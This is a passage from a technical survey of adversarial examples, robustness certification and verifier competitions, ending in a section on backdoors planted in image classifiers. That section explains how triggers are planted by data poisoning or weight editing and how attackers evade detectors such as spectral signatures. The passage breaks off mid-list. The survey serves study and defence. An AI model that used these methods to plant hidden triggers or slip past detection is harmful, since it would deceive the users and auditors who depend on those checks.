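| Changed images, target is always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because every picture of a dog in it has the label "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like would call them frogs and score close to zero, so the actual network's score of 43.7% must come from the perturbations.

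In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 48.20% robust accuracy, compared with 4.49% for ordinary training on the originals and 82.48% for adversarial training. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. At a budget of 0.5, the figures were 21.85%, 0.0% and 70.90%. The rebuilt images thus gave more than half of the benefit of adversarial training at the smaller budget but less than a third at the larger one.

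The online journal Distill published several replies, collected in Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that with random target labels, the perturbations can also carry a little robust information about the target. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the next-class version controls for this, since its robust features point to the wrong label. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggested that the new network might only be copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures, so any copying has to go through features that both can learn.

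Nakkiran (2019) challenged the general claim more seriously in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Their experiment shows that useful fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples but doesn't rule out others.

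*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that machine learning needs a theory of artifacts to settle the philosophical question of whether these features are real properties of the world or artifacts of how people make and process images. The answer matters in practice because a classifier that ignores a real property loses information.

### The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

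If fragile features help to predict labels, a classifier that ignores them should make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple setting in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability, say, 90%. It also has many weak features, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label. One weak feature predicts the label poorly, but with 100 of them and $\eta = 0.3$, their average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time.

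An attacker who may shift each number by $2\eta = 0.6$ can make the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input. Now take any classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack:

- The strong feature is misleading on 10% of clean inputs. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least nine in ten of these right, by relying on the weak features.
- After the attack, an input whose strong feature is correct looks just like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is misleading. The classifier will therefore get at least nine in ten of these wrong.

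Its robust accuracy is at most 9%. A classifier that looks only at the strong feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered input is no longer a proper adversarial example, because it now looks more like a genuine member of the other class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that pictures from different classes in standard test sets are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. It concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification. Such a classifier may still be hard to find. The most robust networks remain 6 to 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary ones, which could reflect a weakness in current training methods.

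### Limits of computation, data and size

A robust classifier might exist without any practical way to learn it. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn constructed a task with a robust classifier and proved that learning one is hard for methods that use only averages over the data, as many common methods do. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), Bubeck, Lee and colleagues then built a task where the robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs, but learning one is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption.

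An ordinary classifier could still do well on such a task if each input also contained a faint number, +0.01 or −0.01, that gave away the label. A learner that found this number would classify every unaltered input correctly, but an attacker could flip its answer by changing the number by 0.02. A robust classifier also exists, but finding it would require solving the hard problem. These tasks are artificial, and nothing suggests that telling cats from dogs involves a hidden cryptographic problem. Four years later, cryptographers used computational hardness to plant flaws in classifiers.

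Robust learning may also need more data. Ludwig Schmidt and others described a setting with $d$-dimensional inputs in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples.

In 2021 Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a law about the size of the network. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. For a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy training labels more closely than the noise would justify, they showed that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

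$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting the labels of $n$ training examples, each made up of $d$ numbers, takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly $nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 50,000 parameters against 154 million. If the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways, the second number falls in proportion. The law gives a minimum size, but a network of that size may still not be robust. The law also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a way that fits the isoperimetric argument.

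### Superposition

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to explain adversarial examples by how networks store features. A network layer with 20 units produces a list of 20 numbers, and many researchers think that each feature corresponds to a direction in that 20-dimensional space. The layer can represent 100 features if few of them are active at once, but then the directions can't all be perpendicular. This arrangement is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates others.

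Suppose a "cat" direction overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other directions. An ordinary picture activates three of the 200 at strength 1, which adds 0.15 to the "cat" signal, and the network can learn to ignore that. An attacker who activates all 200 at strength 0.1 adds 1.0. As in the linear argument, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features instead of pixels.

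Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement matters as well as the amount of superposition.

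Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a real image network, ResNet18. Nobody knows how to measure its superposition directly, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs ResNet18's internal signals from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but images from the one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many. Gorton and Lewis could not run the test their claim most needs, which is to change the superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changes.

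Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. In small networks with a layer too narrow to keep every class separate, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions. PGD found attacks in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored 0). When the layer was wide enough to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

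They also tested whether attacks transferred between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a larger image network and measured how well overlaps between the final class directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. With two units for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's ordinary accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten units, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so the overlaps explained little about the attack in this more realistic network. Superposition in earlier layers, which the test didn't measure, could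 still matter. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats overlap as a potential target for attacks and presents the primary-cause proposal as a broader interpretation.

### Class regions that fill the space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) returned to geometry but looked at what networks learn. For each class, they studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was that confident, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in.

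For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region of inputs assigned to one class extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 directions by similar measures. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then nearly every picture is close to an input that the network labels "cat". CLIP, a network that matches images to text, had regions just as large for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

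Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. For a few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions, the images grown from noise looked like dogs or deer. But the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the regions may account for part of this correlation. A vulnerable network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples are still mostly noise, which varies in every direction. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. The 90% confidence threshold also isn't equivalent across networks, since robust ones are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly.

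### Is the flaw unavoidable?

Ordinary training produces linearity, fragile features and oversized class regions because it never penalises them. A better training method could remove them, and adversarial training already partly does. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, deep networks can represent robust functions, so their design does not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, Gorton and Lewis argue, making a network robust means giving up the extra features it gains by having features share directions. A larger network could perhaps do without those extra features, and under Bubeck and Sellke's law, smoothness also requires more parameters. Extra parameters wouldn't help with the tasks that Bubeck and his colleagues constructed, because no efficient method finds the robust classifier.

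Only the geometric argument and the trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and each applies to a particular kind of data. Photographs are probably neither kind, at least for the perturbation sizes usually studied. The small changes that fool networks don't fool people, so there is at least one accurate and fairly robust way to classify photographs.

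## 2017 onward: proofs that a classifier is robust

One can prove that an image has no adversarial example nearby without knowing why adversarial examples exist. The proof has to show that the score of the image's label stays ahead of every other score, whatever an attacker does within the budget. For an input $x^*$ with label $y$, the condition is

$$\min_{\|x-x^*\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(f(x)_y-f(x)_i\big)>0\quad\text{for every other label } i$$

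where $f(x)_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ and $p$ indicates the norm. An attack such as PGD may miss the true minimum, whereas a certificate needs a positive number that is certain to be no larger than it.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as an algorithm that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" when asked whether a classifier is robust within a given radius of an input. A sound verifier never certifies an input that has an adversarial example within the radius. A complete verifier, given enough time, certifies every robust input. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that runs the PGD attack and answers "true" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete.

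### Splitting each ReLU into cases

Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The rest of the network consists of weighted sums. Once a verifier fixes whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network becomes linear, and standard software can find the lowest score.

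Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad \text{score}=0.3-h_1-h_2$$

The label changes if the score falls below zero. At the origin the score is 0.3, and the attacker may move each input by up to 0.1, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ can differ by at most 0.2. There are two cases:

- If $x_1\ge x_2$, then $h_2=0$ and the score is $0.3-(x_1-x_2)$, which is at least 0.1.
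- If $x_1<x_2$, then $h_1=0$ and the score is $0.3-(x_2-x_1)$, which is also at least 0.1.

The score stays positive in both cases, so the verifier can certify the origin.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied case splitting to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, which makes $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of cases. Their verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs and splits a ReLU only when it cannot settle the question otherwise. Some of its runs still took days, and others never finished. The same questions are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 questions within 116 seconds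 each.

Another exact method leaves the splitting to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general-purpose optimiser that handles both continuous variables and yes-or-no variables. Suppose that the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The verifier describes the ReLU's output $h$ with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a)$$

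These conditions force $h=z$ when $a=1$ and $h=0$ when $a=0$. Tight bounds $l$ and $u$ help a lot, because a ReLU whose input cannot change sign does not need the variable $a$.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example in a given region is NP-complete. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

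The proof builds a network from a 3-SAT formula. This is a list of clauses like "A or B or not C", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause needs only one hidden unit to check it. For "A or B or not C", the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ equals 1 if the clause is false (A and B are false and C is true) and 0 otherwise. Subtracting all these units from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas.

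To stop an attacker from using input values such as 0.5, a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ over all the inputs, which is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The first output can therefore be 1 while the second is 0 exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast complete verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

This applies to the hardest networks, and many practical ones are easier. Four tools in the 2026 competition settled all 100 of these formulas, each with up to 100 variables.

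### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. The cheapest version, interval bound propagation, computes the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, one layer at a time. If a layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, and its inputs lie within $r$ of the centre $c$, then its outputs lie within $r'$ of $c'$, where

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. To pass an interval through a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU to both ends.

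In the example, $x_1-x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on the score is then $0.3-0.2-0.2=-0.1$, and the verifier must return "unknown". The bound is too low because it allows $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 0.2 at the same time, although that would require $x_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $x_2$.

Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For a ReLU whose input lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$,

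$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

With $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, this gives $h_1\le 0.5(x_1-x_2)+0.1$ and $h_2\le 0.5(x_2-x_1)+0.1$. When the verifier adds these bounds, the inputs cancel, so $h_1+h_2\le 0.2$ and the score is at least 0.1. The linear bound happens to be exact here, but in a deep network each ReLU adds some slack, which can build up from layer to layer.

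Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used this kind of relaxation in a 2018 paper. They replaced each ReLU with the triangle of points that satisfy $h\ge 0$, $h\ge z$ and the upper line, which turns verification into a linear program. They then showed how to get a valid bound from the program's dual with about as much work as computing a gradient. CROWN, published the same year by Huan Zhang and others, passes pairs of linear bounds through the network and can choose a different $\alpha$ for each ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the values of $\alpha$ that give the best final bound.

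### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers now combine fast bounds with case splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works roughly as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds over the whole region. If the lowest possible score is positive, the input is certified.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input could have either sign, and split the problem into two.
3. Compute new bounds for each half, using the known sign as an extra constraint.
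4. Drop every subproblem whose lowest score is positive, and keep splitting the others until none are left or time runs out.

The β in the name refers to how the verifier includes the extra constraints in its bounds, which lets it process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming. In the worst case, the number of subproblems still doubles with every split.

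One competitor, SuperSimple, does not use splitting. It runs PGD to look for an adversarial example, then tries to find a proof with CROWN and α-CROWN. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Splitting accounts for only part of this difference, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

### Training networks that can be certified

Even the best verifiers can certify few predictions of an ordinary adversarially trained network. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 that had a robust accuracy of 73.26% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. With up to 600 seconds per image, a branch-and-bound verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, though the network is probably robust on most of them. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 41.62% and the verifier certified none.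 The verifier runs out of time because so many of the network's ReLUs could be either active or inactive within the budget.

Certified training changes the network so that the bounds become tight. It minimises an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, computed by bound propagation, instead of the loss on the worst input that an attack finds. Interval bounds work best for this, even though they are the loosest kind. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) cite two explanations in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Tighter bounds make the training loss less smooth and harder to minimise, and training on interval bounds makes the intervals themselves tighter. A network trained this way would tend to avoid pairs like $h_1$ and $h_2$, for which interval bounds are loose.

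Training only on interval bounds costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so recent methods mix the two losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

The best mix depends on the size of the perturbation allowed. For CIFAR-10, De Palma gave the interval loss a weight of 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Melis and De Palma each improve on this by using a second, adversarially trained network as a teacher. Melis and colleagues train the new network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

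Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues compare:

| Training loss | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| Attack and interval bounds mixed | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| Mixed, with a teacher | 79.21% | 65.08% |

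### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier and leaves the network alone. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved an exact guarantee for it. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, notes from an MIT course, give the version for two labels. If the network returns the more common label with probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, then the smoothed classifier returns the same label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

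$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so $R\approx 0.64$.

The theorem holds for any base function, because the proof considers the worst function that is consistent with $p$. Suppose an attacker moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies of the new input come from the same bell-shaped cloud, shifted by $\delta$. To lose the most votes, the base function should return the common label only in the places that the shift makes less likely. The worst arrangement turns out to be a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with the common label on the side that the attacker is moving away from. The probability of that label then falls from $p$ to

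$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and the probability stays above 50% until the move reaches 0.64. These lower bounds also hold for every other base function with the same $p$.

The proof uses nothing about the network except $p$, so it holds for a network of any size and design, even one with an adversarial example next to every input. For this reason, researchers have also considered smoothing as a defence against backdoors. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so someone who runs the network without the noise gets no guarantee.

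A larger $\sigma$ increases the radius for a given $p$ but usually lowers $p$. With no noise, the smoothed classifier is the same as the network, and with extreme noise it gives every input the same label. The network also has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training doesn't teach it to do. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) gives this as the reason smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly in practice. One can either train the network on noisy images or first remove most of the noise with a separate model. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that smoothing also shrinks decision regions and so makes accuracy uneven across classes.

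### Sampling error and the largest possible radius

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. To be safe, the certifier uses a lower confidence limit in place of $p$. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the certified radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. With more than two labels, the runner-up matters too. *Position* (2025) gives the radius as

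$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_1})-\Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_2})\Big)$$

where $\underline{p_1}$ is the lower confidence limit for the most common label and $\overline{p_2}$ is the upper limit for the runner-up. These certificates are probabilistic, and at 99.9% confidence, the procedure may give a radius that is too large up to once in 1,000 times.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the certifier cannot conclude that $p=1$. At 99.9% confidence, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$, which for $\sigma=0.5$ gives:

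| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for $p$ | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.9999993 | 2.41 |

Going from 100,000 copies to 10 million takes 100 times as much computation and raises the cap by about a quarter. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ would double the cap, but 0.5 is already half the full brightness range.

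### Smoothing in high dimensions

The smoothing theorem certifies robustness in ℓ2 distance, so it gives weak ℓ∞ certificates for large images. Changing each of $d$ numbers by $\varepsilon$ produces an ℓ2 change of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, the radius of 0.64 corresponds to about 3/255 per pixel. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers, it corresponds to about 0.4/255, which is less than half a brightness level.

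Certifying a photograph at 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12. With 100,000 noisy copies, that radius requires noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. Noise that strong would leave nothing of the picture.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius $\varepsilon$ for every base function must have a standard deviation of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ on nearly every pixel. The same year, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels, the largest ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Both results apply to methods that treat the network as an arbitrary function. A method that also used the network's weights might do better, but it would have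 the difficulties of bound propagation.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives the highest certified accuracies that Ladner, Melis and De Palma report in their 2026 papers. All these figures are for ℓ∞ budgets and come from deterministic proofs.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Seven-layer ReLU network (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.54% | 66.04% |
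| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Seven-layer ReLU network (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet (as cited by Melis and colleagues) | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider seven-layer ReLU network (Ladner and colleagues) | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Seven-layer ReLU network (De Palma) | 28.62% | 14.12% |

SortNet is built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input number. If the top score leads by more than twice the budget, no attack within that budget can change the label, and the verifier needs no case splitting. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at the larger CIFAR-10 budget. SortNet does much worse at 2/255, with a certified accuracy of 56.94%.

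The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is a little over half the best robust accuracy, 75.28%. Little of this gap comes from failed proofs, because the network of Melis and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 36.69% against AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network with the same seven layers reaches 41.99%, so making the network verifiable lowers its robust accuracy by about five points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the much larger networks and training sets used to set the records for robust accuracy.

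At smaller budgets, verifiers sometimes run out of time. The CIFAR-10 network in the first row had 658 timeouts among 10,000 test images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. If all of those images were robust, the network's true robust accuracy would be 72.62%, compared with its certified accuracy of 66.04%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.28% but 1,433 timeouts, so it may be the more robust of the two.

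For full-size ImageNet photographs, the main certified results come from smoothing. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by removing the noise with a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of a brightness level per pixel if the attacker spreads it evenly over the photograph.

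*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison falls from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range. The new method avoids most of the sampling by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network. The result is only as reliable as the approximation, so these figures shouldn't be treated as equivalent to those from sampling the network itself.

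The same comparison shows that smoothing depends heavily on training with noise. Without such training, the best earlier method has a certified accuracy of 10.2% at a radius of 0.5, about the same as random guessing.

### The largest networks verified

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with one penalty. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108 and no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

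The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that takes full-size ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties about it, some of which allow changes to a single pixel value and others to all 150,528. Proving 18 selected properties doesn't establish a certified accuracy, however, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The competition's two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN certified only 123 of 200 images on them at a budget of 1/255.

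Another tool, ACT, reported that it had certified all 200. This may be correct, but the test could not have exposed a mistake, because the test's designers had removed images for which they could find an adversarial example. A program that always answered "robust" would probably also have scored 200. On a different set of 72 questions, ACT received seven penalties. A soundness proof for a verifier's method doesn't guarantee that its code is free of bugs. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

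### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that one classifier gives the same label to every input within a given radius of one input, measured in a given norm. A certificate for a picture of a stop sign at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 doesn't cover a change of 3/255, a small rotation or another picture of the same sign.

A certificate shows that the label stays the same near an input, but that label may be wrong. A classifier that calls every picture a cat would get a certificate for every input at any radius. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by counting only test images that the classifier labels correctly, but measuring it requires knowing the correct labels.

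A certified accuracy of 66% is a good estimate of how often the verifier will succeed on new images from the same source, but it doesn't show which ones. Getting a certificate for a new image requires running the verifier on it, which can take many minutes or, with smoothing, 100,000 runs of the network. An attacker can also start from an image that the verifier failed to certify.

Deterministic certificates usually apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues show that rounding can make the deployed network behave differently. Within these limits, a valid certificate holds no matter who trained the network or why, because the proof depends only on the function the network computes.

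## 2017 to 2025: planted backdoors, their detectors and networks built to deceive verifiers

Researchers were planting backdoors in neural networks five years before cryptographers proved that a backdoor could be undetectable. Researchers soon developed tests that found many of these early backdoors, and then backdoors that passed the tests. From 2020 onward, other researchers looked for flaws that could get past a verifier. They found that certificates can be false because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computers running the networks round their numbers.

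### Poisoned data and edited weights

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who, like the bank with its loan classifier, pay someone else to train a network or start from one that a stranger has trained. A dishonest trainer can add a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images, give them a chosen label, and then train as usual. For a digit classifier, the trainer could put a white square in the corner of 500 out of 50,000 images and label all 500 "7". The network learns to read digits from the other images, but it also learns to associate the square with "7", because every training image with the square has that label.

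The user's test images have no square, so the network does as well on them as one without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also trained a classifier for US traffic signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Retraining the network for another task didn't remove the backdoor, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees the sticker in use can copy it, because the pattern itself is the key.

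A trainer can also plant a backdoor after training, without any poisoned data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, describes how to do this by editing weights directly. An honestly trained network has some units that respond to arbitrary patterns and barely affect its output. The attack strengthens a path from such units to the output, so that they determine the output when the trigger is present and have little effect otherwise. Across four datasets, the trigger worked more than 96% of the time. Editing weights gives the attacker more freedom than poisoning data does, and the researchers used that freedom to avoid the traces that detectors look for.

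### Spectral signatures

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry published a test for poisoned training data in 2018. It uses an image's representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its output layer. A poisoned picture of a plane with the label "bird" has little in common with real birds, so the network must rely heavily on the trigger to get the label right. This tends to shift the representations of all the poisoned images in the same direction. The test looks for that shift, which its designers call a spectral signature:

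1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of the training images that have it, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its component in that direction, and discard the images with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the images with one label have the trigger, and the trigger shifts their representations by a distance $\Delta$ in one direction. This adds $q(1-q)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the variance would otherwise be 1 in every direction, then with $q$ at 5% and $\Delta$ at 10, the variance in the trigger's direction rises to 5.75, and step 3 finds that direction. A typical poisoned image then scores about 90 and a typical clean one about 1. If $\Delta$ is only 2, the variance rises by 0.19,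 which ordinary differences between birds can easily hide.

An attacker can therefore pass the test by keeping $\Delta$ small. In 2019 Te Juin Lester Tan and Reza Shokri did so by penalising the network during training for any difference between the representations of clean and triggered images. Xiangyu Qi and others later made the shift harder to find by poisoning only the training data. They included some images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the network relied less on the trigger.

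The test also requires the training data. A client who receives only the weights can't run it, and a trainer who edits the weights leaves no trace in the data. In 2023 Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues, including Mądry, identified the more basic problem that, without assumptions about what natural data looks like, nobody can distinguish a trigger from any other feature that predicts the label. Ordinary networks already rely on predictive features that people can't see, so a trigger doesn't stand out merely for being strange.

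### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the network and some clean images. It tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each label $t$, it searches for a small patch that makes the network give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_x L\big(\theta,\;(1-m)\,x+m\,p,\;t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern $p$ replaces the image there. The first term is small when the patched images get the label $t$, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises large masks. Making a network without a backdoor label every image "7" should take a fairly large patch. A backdoor lets a small trigger produce its label, so the patch for that label should be unusually small.

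To find unusual masks, the method compares each mask's size with the median, in units of the typical deviation from the median. Suppose the masks for ten digits have sizes 12, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 72.5 and the median deviation from it is 7.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 if the sizes are normally distributed. The smallest mask is 5.4 of these standard deviations below the median. The method flags any mask more than 2 below, so it would report a backdoor for that digit.

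The search assumes that one small patch sends every image to the same label, and attackers have found several ways around this:

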